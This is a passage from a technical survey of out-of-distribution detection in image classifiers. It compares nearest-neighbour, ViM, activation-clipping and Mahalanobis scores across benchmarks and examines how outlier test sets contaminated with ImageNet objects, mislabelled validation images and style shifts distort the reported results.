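where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored vector. If even the k-th neighbour is close, the image lies in a region with many training images and counts as ID. The score needs no class labels, means or covariances.

Scaling feature vectors to unit length was essential. ID images tend to have longer vectors than outliers, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point the same way. For example, an ID vector of length 20 is 10 away from a stored vector of length 10 in the same direction, while an outlier of length 3, at an angle of 60 degrees to the stored vector, is only 8.9 away. After scaling, the ID vector is 0 away and the outlier is 1 away. On one ImageNet network, scaling lowered the average FPR95 by 61 points.

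The best k depends on the dataset. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Fifty neighbours cover a small part of a CIFAR-10 class, which has 5,000 training images. An ImageNet class has about 1,200, so the distance to the 1,000th neighbour spans most of a class and reflects little of its fine local structure.

The distance to the k-th neighbour is also a density estimate. With n stored vectors of m features, and r the distance to the k-th neighbour, the estimated density is

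p̂(z) = k / (c · n · rᵐ⁻¹)

where c is a constant. Rejecting images with a large r is therefore the textbook density rule again, applied to features instead of pixels. Sun and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal if outliers are equally likely to appear anywhere the ID density is low. Near-OOD images probably violate this condition, since their features tend to crowd close to those of known classes.

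Storing the features of all 1.2 million ImageNet training images for nearest-neighbour search takes about 10 gigabytes, at 2,048 features per image and four bytes per number, while the means and covariance matrix for Mahalanobis distance need about 25 megabytes. On an ordinary ResNet-50, a random 1% of the images, with k reduced to 10, worked just as well (an FPR95 of 54.3%, against 54.7% with all of them). Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, add that an operator who updates the reference set must also maintain a search index over it. Using a fast search library, Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image, against 7.0 for the softmax score, but Zhang and colleagues list nearest neighbours among the methods that can be orders of magnitude slower.

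On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets was 29.2% for nearest neighbours, 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance, 38.0% for energy and 57.7% for softmax. Despite its higher average, Mahalanobis distance was much better than nearest neighbours on SVHN (9.2% against 28.0%), but it was much worse on cropped LSUN scenes (67.7% against 18.5%).

On ImageNet with an ordinary ResNet-50, nearest neighbours did better than energy on average only because of Textures. Their average FPR95 was 54.7%, compared with 58.4% for energy, and on Textures the figures were 10.9% and 53.7%. Energy did better on iNaturalist and two sets of scene photographs. The paper's main ImageNet claim, a reduction of 25 points, compares nearest neighbours with Mahalanobis distance on a different network, which was trained contrastively to pull images of the same class together in feature space. This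 training lowered the FPR95 of nearest neighbours to 38.5%.

### Older outlier detectors on the same features

Statisticians and data miners had general-purpose outlier detectors long before 2022, and any of them can run on a network's features. Sun and colleagues tried several on a contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network:

- An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags points that a few splits are enough to isolate.
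- A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the dense part of the data.
- The local outlier factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours.
- A principal component test looks for large values along directions in which the training data barely vary.

The table gives averages over the five OOD datasets.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
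| Isolation forest | 65.5% | 77.0% |
| One-class SVM | 52.3% | 65.2% |
| Principal component test | 37.3% | 83.1% |
| Local outlier factor | 40.1% | 93.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 11.1% | 97.9% |

All five detectors used the same features, so differences between networks can't explain the gap, but differences in tuning might explain part of it. Sun and colleagues searched for a good k for their own method but reported a single setting for each of the others. The one-class SVM's setting allowed up to half of the training images to fall outside the boundary, which seems unfavourable for a detector that should accept 95% of ID images. The local outlier factor was tested more fairly, with the same k = 50, and had by far the best AUROC of the older methods. It may have done worse than the plain distance because it corrects for differences in local density, which can let an outlier near a sparse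 class pass as ID.

The comparison leaves out kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every stored vector and adds the bumps up. Like the k-th neighbour distance, it estimates density, but it uses a fixed bump width instead of a radius that adapts to the data.

### A residual as an extra logit

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces virtual-logit matching, which uses information that the logits lack. The last layer of a ResNet-50 turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so a feature vector can change in many directions without changing any logit. The method measures part of this missing information and appends it to the logits as if it were the logit of one more class.

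The method first moves the origin of feature space to the point o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b, where W and b are the weights and constants of the last layer and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. Measured from there, every logit is a weighted sum of features with no added constant. With the training features, measured from o, as the rows of a matrix X, the D eigenvectors of XᵀX with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace. As *In or Out?* (2023), the paper that introduced NINCO, explains, the idea is that meaningful features lie in this subspace, while the features of outliers also extend outside it. The part of a new image's vector x outside the subspace is its residual, x⊥. ViM converts its length into a virtual logit:

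l₀ = α ‖x⊥‖

α = Σᵢ maxₖ lₖ(xᵢ) / Σᵢ ‖xᵢ⊥‖

Both sums run over training images, so α gives the virtual logit the same average size as the largest real one. The score is the softmax probability of the virtual class:

ViM(x) = exp(l₀) / (exp(l₀) + Σₖ exp(lₖ))

A high score marks an outlier. The score ranks images in the same order as α‖x⊥‖ + E(x), where E is the energy from the earlier section on logit scores.

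Suppose a network has three features and two classes, and the principal subspace is the plane of the first two features. On the training images, the largest logit averages 4 and the residual averages 0.5, so α = 4/0.5 = 8. Two new images have the same logits, 4 and 1, so any score based only on logits is the same for both. Their residuals are 0.4 and 1.0, so their virtual logits are 3.2 and 8, and their ViM scores are 30% and 98%. A training image with the same logits and an average residual would score 49%, so these scores are not probabilities of being an outlier.

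Wang and colleagues used D = 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and D = 512 for the others. Results changed little over a wide range of D. The table shows AUROCs for BiT, a variant of ResNet trained on ImageNet. Other researchers built ImageNet-O by selecting images that fool detectors.

| Score | Textures | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.1% | 84.8% | 84.5% | 63.6% |
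| Residual alone | 97.7% | 80.6% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| ViM | 98.9% | 91.5% | 89.3% | 83.9% |

The combination beats both of its parts on every dataset. It helps least on iNaturalist, where two other detectors did better than ViM. The plant images in iNaturalist had the smallest average residual of the four datasets, 4.65 against 8.16 for Textures, so the extra logit gave a weaker signal. An outlier far out along a main direction, like the point (25, 25) in the two-feature sketch, has no residual, and ViM will miss it if its logits are also large.

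ViM had the highest average AUROC on each of six networks. The choice of metric still matters, because on DeiT, a vision transformer, ODIN had a better FPR95 than ViM (63.9% versus 70.0%).

One subspace for all classes may also be too coarse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested a related score, the error in reconstructing a feature vector from its principal components. The score performed better with the components of the predicted class than with shared components in all 32 comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on transformers.

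### Clipping and pruning activations

ViM adds information to the logits. Another group of detectors removes some. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found that outliers often produce a few very large feature values in an ImageNet ResNet-50, while ID images activate the features more evenly. These spikes can push a logit up and make an outlier look familiar. ReAct caps every feature at a limit c before the last layer:

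h̄ᵢ = min(hᵢ, c)

The detector then usually computes the energy score from the new logits. With c at the 90th percentile of ID feature values, the average FPR95 on ImageNet fell from 58.4% to 31.4%. At the 99th percentile it was 44.6%, and at the 65th it was 74.6%, worse than without clipping. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using images of pure noise, so they needed no real outliers. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell only slightly, from 35.6% to 32.9%.

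ASH, from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), instead sets an image's small activations, which are most of them, to zero. It then lightly adjusts the rest and again computes the energy.

Clipping and pruning catch different outliers. Suppose a class's logit is the sum of four features. An ID image has features (1.3, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7), one outlier has (3.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and another has (1, 1, 1, 1), so all three have a logit of 4. Clipping features at 1.3 lowers the first outlier's logit to 1.9 and leaves the other two images at 4. Pruning the smaller half of each image's features gives 2.4 for the ID image, 3.6 for the first outlier and 2 for the second. Pruning therefore helps detect the second outlier but makes the first score as more in-distribution than the ID image.

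Clipping can also fail. On RepVGG, a convolutional network, Wang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 49.1% for ReAct, no better than guessing, compared with 76.4% for the energy score without clipping.

### A controlled comparison

The papers above used different networks, outliers and tuning procedures. *OpenOOD v1.5*, first released in 2023 and revised in 2024, tested all of these detectors with one procedure. It is now dated, since it lacks results for Mahalanobis++ and other recent detectors, but it remains useful because it holds so much fixed.

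Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1k they used one publicly available ResNet-50, so those figures don't show how much results vary between training runs. Detectors with settings to tune could use validation outliers from classes that don't appear in the test outliers. The CIFAR benchmarks used 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 held-out classes for this, and the ImageNet benchmarks used 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. The near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet for CIFAR-10, and from SSB-hard and NINCO for both ImageNet benchmarks. A separate version of the benchmark adds covariate-shifted ID images. The table gives AUROCs in per cent.

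| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-1k, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1k, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 | 81.57 | 71.10 | 92.96 | 90.18 |
| ViM | 88.68 | 78.68 | 72.08 | 93.48 | 92.68 |
| Softmax confidence | 88.03 | 83.34 | 76.02 | 90.73 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 82.50 | 75.89 | 91.21 | 89.47 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 81.87 | 77.38 | 90.42 | 93.67 |
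| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 61.93 | 55.44 | 89.72 | 74.25 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 82.38 | 78.17 | 78.49 | 95.74 |

On near-OOD images, nearest neighbours drop from first on CIFAR-10 to second-last on ImageNet-1k, while ASH rises from last to first. Chance differences between training runs don't explain the CIFAR-10 order, since the gap between the two methods is 15 points and the standard deviation over the three runs was only 0.2 points for nearest neighbours and 1.0 for ASH. Mahalanobis distance had a larger standard deviation of 2.4 points.

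On ImageNet-1k, nearest neighbours and ViM lose to softmax confidence on near-OOD images but still beat it on far-OOD images, by 5.0 and 7.5 points respectively. It would therefore be too broad to conclude that nearest neighbours don't scale to ImageNet. The order of ASH and softmax confidence reverses between CIFAR and ImageNet on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

How the network was trained can matter more than the choice of detector. Training with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1k from 78.2% to 82.2%. That gain is nearly twice ASH's lead over softmax confidence on the network with standard training.

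### What could cause the reversals

Moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1k changes the number of classes, the image size, the network and the outliers all at once. The other two benchmarks help separate the effects of these changes. CIFAR-100 uses the same architecture as CIFAR-10, with the same 512 features, image size and number of training images. On its near-OOD images, ViM already trails softmax confidence by 5.3 points (75.0% against 80.3%), and Mahalanobis distance has fallen to 58.7%. Larger images, a deeper network or longer feature vectors can't have caused these differences in performance from CIFAR-10.

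Other factors change along with the number of classes, which is the most obvious explanation for the difference. Each CIFAR-100 class has a tenth as many training images as a CIFAR-10 class, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 95.1% on CIFAR-10 to 77.3% on CIFAR-100. The near-OOD images also differ, because CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD dataset. An experiment that varied the number of classes and kept the number of images per class fixed would be more convincing.

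Nearest neighbours fall below softmax confidence on ImageNet-200, again with a ResNet-18, so this reversal doesn't require a ResNet-50 either. ASH is best compared with energy, the score it modifies. Its pruning lowers performance by 12.3 points on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images, makes almost no difference on ImageNet-200, and raises performance by 2.3 points on ImageNet-1k. Both the network and the number of classes change between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1k, and we can't separate their effects using the published results.

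Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of architecture directly by running the detectors on two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, with the same ImageNet data and outliers. ASH and ReAct, the two best on ResNet-50, both became much worse, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did much better than on ResNet-50. The transformers were about five points more accurate than the ResNet-50 but showed no clear overall advantage at detection. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most detectors suit convolutional networks because researchers designed them on ResNets. ReAct may do worse on transformers because the theory behind it assumes features that are never negative, as in a ResNet, and transformer features can be negative. That can't fully explain the drop, because ReAct also failed on RepVGG, which is a convolutional network.

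The evidence that the number of features is a cause is weaker. If ViM helped mainly by recovering what the last layer discards, it should help little on a network with fewer features than classes, because that network's last layer does not have to discard anything. Wang and colleagues had mixed results on two such networks, ViT-B/16 and DeiT, which both have 768 features for 1,000 classes. ViM improved on energy's AUROC by only 1.3 points on the ViT, where energy already reached 94.9%, but by 12.5 points on DeiT, about the same as on BiT, which has 2,048 features.

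Two further explanations are plausible but untested. First, near-OOD photographs on ImageNet show objects, so their features may lie mostly inside the principal subspace and close to stored ID vectors, as the small residuals on iNaturalist suggest. Texture images would lie outside the subspace and far from those vectors. Second, tuning may favour different OOD groups on the two benchmarks, because CIFAR's validation outliers come from a near-OOD source and ImageNet's come from OpenImage-O, a far-OOD source. Settings chosen on OpenImage-O may not suit a near-OOD dataset such as NINCO.

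### Rankings on newer backbones

Feature-based detectors rank higher again on more recent transformers. Janiak and colleagues compared detectors on 12 transformers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the networks and the five standard OOD datasets.

| Detector | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 53.0% |
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 40.1% |
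| ViM | 38.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 37.2% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 36.0% |

Nearest neighbours and ViM both beat softmax confidence on all 12 networks. This is a smaller change than it seems, because three of the five datasets are far-OOD. When the OpenOOD results for ResNet-50 are averaged over the same five datasets, nearest neighbours (82.5% AUROC) and ViM (84.4%) are already slightly ahead of softmax (81.5%). Mahalanobis distance has changed far more, since it averaged only 66.7% on the ResNet-50.

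ViM did better than nearest neighbours on seven of the 12 networks and worse on five. The largest gap was on a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, where the FPR95 was 36.1% for ViM and 47.7% for nearest neighbours. Mahalanobis distance also beat nearest neighbours on that network, with 35.7%. But in 2022 Sun and colleagues had found that nearest neighbours beat Mahalanobis distance on all four of their OOD datasets when they used a ViT-B/16. On Textures they measured 70.5% for Mahalanobis distance, while Wang and colleagues measured 25.2% with their own ViT-B/16. Knowing a network's architecture is evidently not enough to predict which detector will work on it.

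Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found a similar dependence on scale for Mahalanobis++. On their small-image benchmarks, it usually beat the plain Mahalanobis distance but rarely ranked among the best detectors. On 47 ImageNet models, it was the best detector in 34% of the cases they tested, more than any other method, while the plain distance was best in 6%.

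## Outlier test sets that contain known classes

The ImageNet comparisons so far assume that the OOD images show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Julian Bitterwolf, Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein checked this assumption in *In or Out?* by inspecting 400 random images from each of the common outlier sets. They found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, which shows environments such as fields and oceans, and in 57.0% of those from Species, which shows animals, plants and fungi. The share was 41.6% for SSB-hard, 25.6% for Textures and 2.5% for the iNaturalist plants. A detector may be right to accept such an image, but the benchmark counts this as an error.

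### How known objects get into the test sets

Some classes in the outlier sets overlap with ImageNet's by definition. Places has a hayfield category, and ImageNet has a class for hay. Fungi, the largest group in Species, mostly coincide with ImageNet's mushroom class. Curators can find many, but not all, of these overlaps by comparing class names. SSB-hard and several other sets draw on ImageNet-21K, whose classes come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. "Alley cat" is neither above nor below ImageNet-1k's cat classes in that hierarchy, yet photographs of alley cats show the same kinds of cats.

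Other known objects appear in the test images by accident. A photograph of the sky may include an airplane, a table knife often lies beside a plate, and many of the images of striped textures show zebras. Removing whole classes doesn't solve this problem. The ViM paper dropped four overlapping categories from Textures, such as "honeycombed", but 20.0% of the remaining images still contained ImageNet objects.

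These figures count an image as OOD only if no ImageNet object is visible anywhere in it. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer labels it "orange" with high confidence, which is correct under this strict rule. Someone who wants the classifier to name the main subject would prefer that it reject the image. The researchers removed such images from the test sets, which avoids the dispute.

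### What contamination does to FPR95

Let p be the share of images in an outlier set that contain known objects. If the detector accepts a share a of those images and a share f of the true outliers, then

measured FPR95 = p · a + (1 − p) · f

In Species, 57% of the outlier test images contain known classes. A detector that accepts 95% of images with known classes would therefore have a measured FPR95 of 54% on Species, even if it rejected every true outlier.

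Contamination can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose classifier A accepts 95% of the images with known objects and 20% of the true outliers, while classifier B accepts 60% and 35%. A is better on both groups. But if 57% of the test set contains known objects (p = 57%), A has a measured FPR95 of 62.8% and B has 49.2%. *In or Out?* gives a real example of the mechanism, a photograph of a desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer recognises the pole and accepts the image, which counts as an error, while a weaker ResNet-50 misses the pole and its low confidence counts as correct.

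In the published results for a ViT-B/16 on Species, 228 of the 400 images contained a known object and 172 did not.

| Score | Accepted, known object | Accepted, true outlier | FPR95, all 400 | FPR95, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 195 of 228 | 70 of 172 | 66.2% | 40.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 170 of 228 | 28 of 172 | 49.5% | 16.3% |

Of the 198 outliers that Mahalanobis distance appeared to miss, 170 were images that contained an ImageNet object. Cleaning the test sets of such images widened its lead over softmax from 17 to 24 points. On Places, the two methods looked almost equal before cleaning, at 58.3% for Mahalanobis distance and 59.5% for softmax. After cleaning, the figures were 32.0% and 39.9%.

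Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* with EVA02-L, a much stronger classifier. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on the same cleaned samples and reported the best one on each set.

| Outlier set | Images with ImageNet objects | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
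| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

The cleaned samples hold only 151 to 383 images each, so differences of a few points between them mean little. The full-set scores for Places, Species and SSB-easy are more informative. They lie well below the share of images with known objects, which is possible only if the detector rejects many of those images. On Places, even a detector that accepted no true outliers could have accepted at most 43% of the images with known objects. The floor in the formula therefore applies only to detectors that recognise known objects reliably, and picking the lowest score on a contaminated set can favour a detector that overlooks them. After cleaning, the best-scoring detector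 on Places changed from NNGuide, which combines logits with nearest neighbours, to Mahalanobis++.

### NINCO and the synthetic tests

*In or Out?* proposes a replacement called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects). It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, 35 of which come from Species and the rest from food, household and other collections. The researchers inspected every image themselves instead of hiring annotators, using a classifier's five best guesses as a reminder of the 1,000 known classes. They left out doubtful cases. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet's orangutan class lists the Bornean species by its Latin name but has other keywords that fit both species.

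Results on NINCO vary widely between classes. The best combination of model and detection method in the study, a ViT-B/16 with Mahalanobis distance, had a mean FPR95 of 27.5% over the 64 classes. It accepted none of the sweet peas as in-distribution, but it accepted 84% of the donuts, which classifiers confuse with ImageNet's bagels, and 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which they confuse with its sea lions. The fur seals are recognisable, since a ViT trained on the larger ImageNet-21K class list labelled 92% of them "fur seal". For an operator who expects a particular kind of outlier, these class results are more useful than the mean.

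The ranking of detectors on this ViT also depended on the test set. ViM had the best average on the older outlier sets, and relative Mahalanobis distance ranked sixth. On NINCO, Mahalanobis distance ranked first and relative Mahalanobis distance second. Contamination probably explains part of the change, because ViM and Mahalanobis distance tied at 22.4% on cleaned samples of the older sets. The rest may come from NINCO's different classes.

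The same paper adds 17 "unit tests", each with 400 synthetic images such as plain black frames, coloured stripes or random noise. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images as in-distribution. Any useful detector should pass them all, but ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. Mahalanobis distance's failures fit the earlier finding that plain images produce short feature vectors. A score that compares only the direction of the feature vector with the class means failed several tests on seven classifiers.

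Good results on photographs don't guarantee good results on simple images. With a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViM had a mean FPR95 of 41.5% on NINCO, better than softmax's 47.2%. But ViM accepted every black and every white frame, while softmax accepted none. A broken or covered camera could produce such frames. A separate brightness check could catch them, but it would not help with less obvious outliers that cause the same failure.

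### ImageNet's label errors as outliers

ImageNet's own validation set, the usual ID data, has the opposite problem, because some of its images show none of the 1,000 classes. Its makers searched the web for pictures of each class and had people check the results. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) notes that these annotators checked a single proposed label instead of choosing among the classes, so someone shown an unfamiliar fish and asked whether it is an electric ray may well say yes.

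Rozumnyi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong, while *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives an estimate of about 20%. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels and found that recent classifiers had improved less on them than on the original ones. The most thorough revision is by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators, helped by model suggestions, relabelled all 50,000 validation images. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, and found more than one ImageNet class in a third of the images and no ImageNet class in 3.8%.

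Fi-ImageNet-1k turns some of these errors into an outlier set. Rozumnyi and colleagues started with 2,597 validation images to which the relabelling project had assigned no class. For each image, annotators had five kinds of evidence:

- a description by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that can read images
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the known classes that an image-and-text model ranked closest
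- the known classes that people often confuse with the original label

Two annotators judged every image independently. If they disagreed, a third joined them, and the three had to reach a unanimous verdict or mark the image as ambiguous. An image counted as OOD only if they could name what it showed and no ImageNet object was visible. The process yielded 655 outliers from 522 classes. One outlier showed a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray in ImageNet. Another 962 images contained a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous.

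Even careful relabelling is unreliable for such pictures. The earlier project had marked 474 of the candidates as showing no ImageNet class, but the new annotators found a known class in 197 of them.

The 655 outliers are 1.3% of the validation set, enough to affect a threshold. A threshold that accepts 95% of the 50,000 images rejects 2,500. A perfect detector would reject all 655 outliers, and they would make up more than a quarter of the rejections counted as false alarms. Current detectors are far from perfect on these images, so the effect on published FPR95 figures is probably small.

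### How low the error gets

With EVA02-L, the best of the 21 detectors had an FPR95 of 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, another hand-checked set. Mahalanobis++ was the best detector on both NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k. The small number of images in Fi-ImageNet-1k can't explain the gap, because the standard error of the 65.0% is only about 1.9 points.

Among the supervised classifiers, DINOv3-7B had a lower figure than EVA02-L, reaching 64.4% using relative Mahalanobis distance with unit-length features, but the difference is well within the sampling error. DINOv3-7B is a large network trained without labels, to which the researchers added a final layer trained on ImageNet. None of the 22 other classifiers they tried did better.

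The lowest figure overall is 51.2%, and it comes from a different kind of system. SigLIP2-g, like CLIP, compares pictures with text. A detector called NegLabel gives it the names of the known classes and a second list of names for things outside them, the negative labels. It computes

s(x) = A / (A + B)

where A is the sum of exp(100 · cosine similarity) between the picture and each known class name, and B is the same sum over the negative labels. A low score marks an outlier.

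Suppose a picture of a Denison barb has a similarity of 0.25 to "electric ray" and 0.28 to "Denison barb", and that all other names can be ignored. If "Denison barb" is among the negative labels, the score is 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%, and the detector rejects the picture. If it is not, and the closest negative label has a similarity of only 0.22, the score is 95.3% and the detector accepts the picture as an electric ray.

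The list that gave an FPR95 of 51.2% combines 5,000 WordNet terms with about 19,600 names that GPT-5.4 proposed as easily confused with the known classes. The GPT-5.4 names alone gave 51.3%, and the WordNet terms alone gave 68.9%. These results may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the sizes of both lists by their results on Fi-ImageNet-1k. When they supplied the true names of the 522 outlier classes, FPR95 fell to 6.0%. No operator could do this in practice, but it shows that the model can recognise most of the outliers when given their names.

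### Why these images are harder

Finer distinctions between classes explain some of the difficulty. The annotators marked 358 of the 655 images as close relatives of the class in their original label, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel. The paper reports separate results for these images only for models like SigLIP2-g. Across eight of these models, the softmax score's FPR95 averaged 83.1% on the close relatives and 75.6% on the other images, compared with 60.9% on NINCO. Leaving out the close relatives would reduce the 19-point gap with NINCO by about four points. The share could differ for EVA02-L, whose gap is 48 points.

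Rozumnyi and colleagues also point out that their outliers come from the same collection process as the ID images, so a detector can't rely on differences in style or resolution. ImageNet-OOD allows a rough test of this explanation because its images come from ImageNet-21K, the parent collection. EVA02-L may have an unfair advantage there because it was trained on ImageNet-21K, so a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1k gives a fairer comparison. Its best FPR95 was 59.4% on NINCO, 64.1% on ImageNet-OOD and 80.2% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The error was thus about five points higher on ImageNet-OOD than on NINCO, which is a small part of the 21-point gap between NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the sets also differ in their classes.

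The most plausible main cause is how the images were selected, since people had already judged that each one showed a known class. Even the images with no closely related class in ImageNet tend to resemble the class in their original label, like a hexagonal pattern labelled as a honeycomb. The relabelling project had also marked 450 of the 655 images as "uncertain", so trained annotators found them hard too.

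ImageNet-O consists of images that fooled a ResNet-50, whereas Fi-ImageNet-1k contains images that fooled people. Replacing a ResNet-50 with the stronger EVA02-L lowered the best FPR95 from 69.2% to 18.0% on ImageNet-O, but only from 80.2% to 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

The original annotators' mistakes may also have led classifiers to accept these outliers. ImageNet's training set comes from the same labelling procedure, so it probably contains similar errors. If some of its "electric rays" are other fish, a classifier learns to accept such fish, and a detector's reference set also includes them. This can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP2-g never trained on ImageNet's labels and still had an FPR95 of 71.8% without negative labels. A direct test would compare the 655 images with pictures that ImageNet's annotators correctly rejected from the same web searches.

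## New objects and changed image styles

Most outlier sets come from a different source than ImageNet. Even with known objects removed, their pictures differ from the training images both in what they show and in how people took, chose and processed them. A detector could do well by reacting only to the second difference. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to change the objects while keeping the collection process. None of the eight newer scores they tested on it beat softmax confidence by as much as one point of AUROC.

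### New classes from the same source

The researchers started from ImageNet-21K, ImageNet's parent collection. They removed the thousand known classes and every class above or below them in WordNet, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed everything under "organism", where WordNet's hierarchy is unreliable. They then spent 20 hours checking the remaining classes and dropped any that labellers confuse with a known class, such as viola (confused with violin). The final set has 31,807 images in 637 classes. It has no animals or plants, so it leaves out confusions like the tayra labelled as a weasel.

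Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, using the settings each detector's inventors chose for ImageNet. The table shows average AUROCs. The ID images are ordinary ImageNet images in the first two columns and ImageNet-R images in the last. ImageNet-R is a set of 30,000 cartoons, sculptures, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

| Detector | ImageNet / OpenImage-O | ImageNet / ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R / ImageNet-OOD |
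|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 36.3% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH leads softmax confidence by 5.5 points and ViM leads it by 4.3, but neither leads on ImageNet-OOD. Among the pictures on which the rankings differ most, ViM tends to reject those that look like textures, and ASH tends to reject those containing text. OpenImage-O appears to have more of both, which may explain the difference in results. The low averages in the bottom three rows are harder to interpret, since settings chosen for one network may not suit the other twelve.

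Every detector scored below 50% in the last column, meaning that it usually rated an ordinary photograph of a new object as more in-distribution than a rendition of a known object. Softmax confidence was the least affected.

### How scores react to style

Renditions may simply look less like ImageNet photographs than images of new objects do. To check this, the researchers measured how far each image lies from its nearest ImageNet image, using the features of a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. They divided each dataset, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD, into 100 groups of images with similar distances. They then computed an AUROC for every group and fitted a straight line to AUROC against distance for each dataset.

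For the energy score, the AUROC that the line predicts at distance zero had a 95% confidence interval of 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The intervals for the two datasets also didn't overlap for ViM and ReAct, but they did for softmax. There may be few images at distance zero, so the ten-point gap for the energy score is only a rough measure of the effect.

The classifier also gets many ImageNet-R images wrong, and the detectors may be reacting to those errors instead of the style. Another comparison counts only correctly classified images to address this. At the threshold that rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD, softmax confidence also rejects 18% of the correctly classified images from ImageNet and 42% of those from ImageNet-R. ViM rejects 22% and 69%. On ImageNet-C, which consists of blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted copies of ImageNet pictures, softmax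 confidence rejects 54% and ViM rejects 85%. An operator who wants to catch most new objects would therefore lose many correct answers whenever the image style changes, and would lose more with ViM.

In one example, a ResNet-50 recognised a photograph of an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and softmax, energy, ViM and ReAct all gave it a higher score than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. After the researchers zoomed in, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, higher than its confidence on 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD images. But energy now scored the photograph above only 83.7% of those images, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%.

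Detection also depends on the size of the change. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected sample of the same classes, and on GenImage, a set of generated pictures. With the changed images counted as OOD, most detectors had AUROCs of only 54% to 59%, so they barely detect mild changes in style. This is useful when such images should be accepted.

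Yang and colleagues also tested seven detectors on ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing, so they argue that no image can be in-distribution for it and every detector should perform at chance. The detectors did perform at chance on ImageNet-OOD, but they scored heavily blurred pictures as more OOD than ordinary ImageNet images, and noisy pictures and renditions as more ID-like. Two other untrained architectures gave similar results, except for ViM on one of them.

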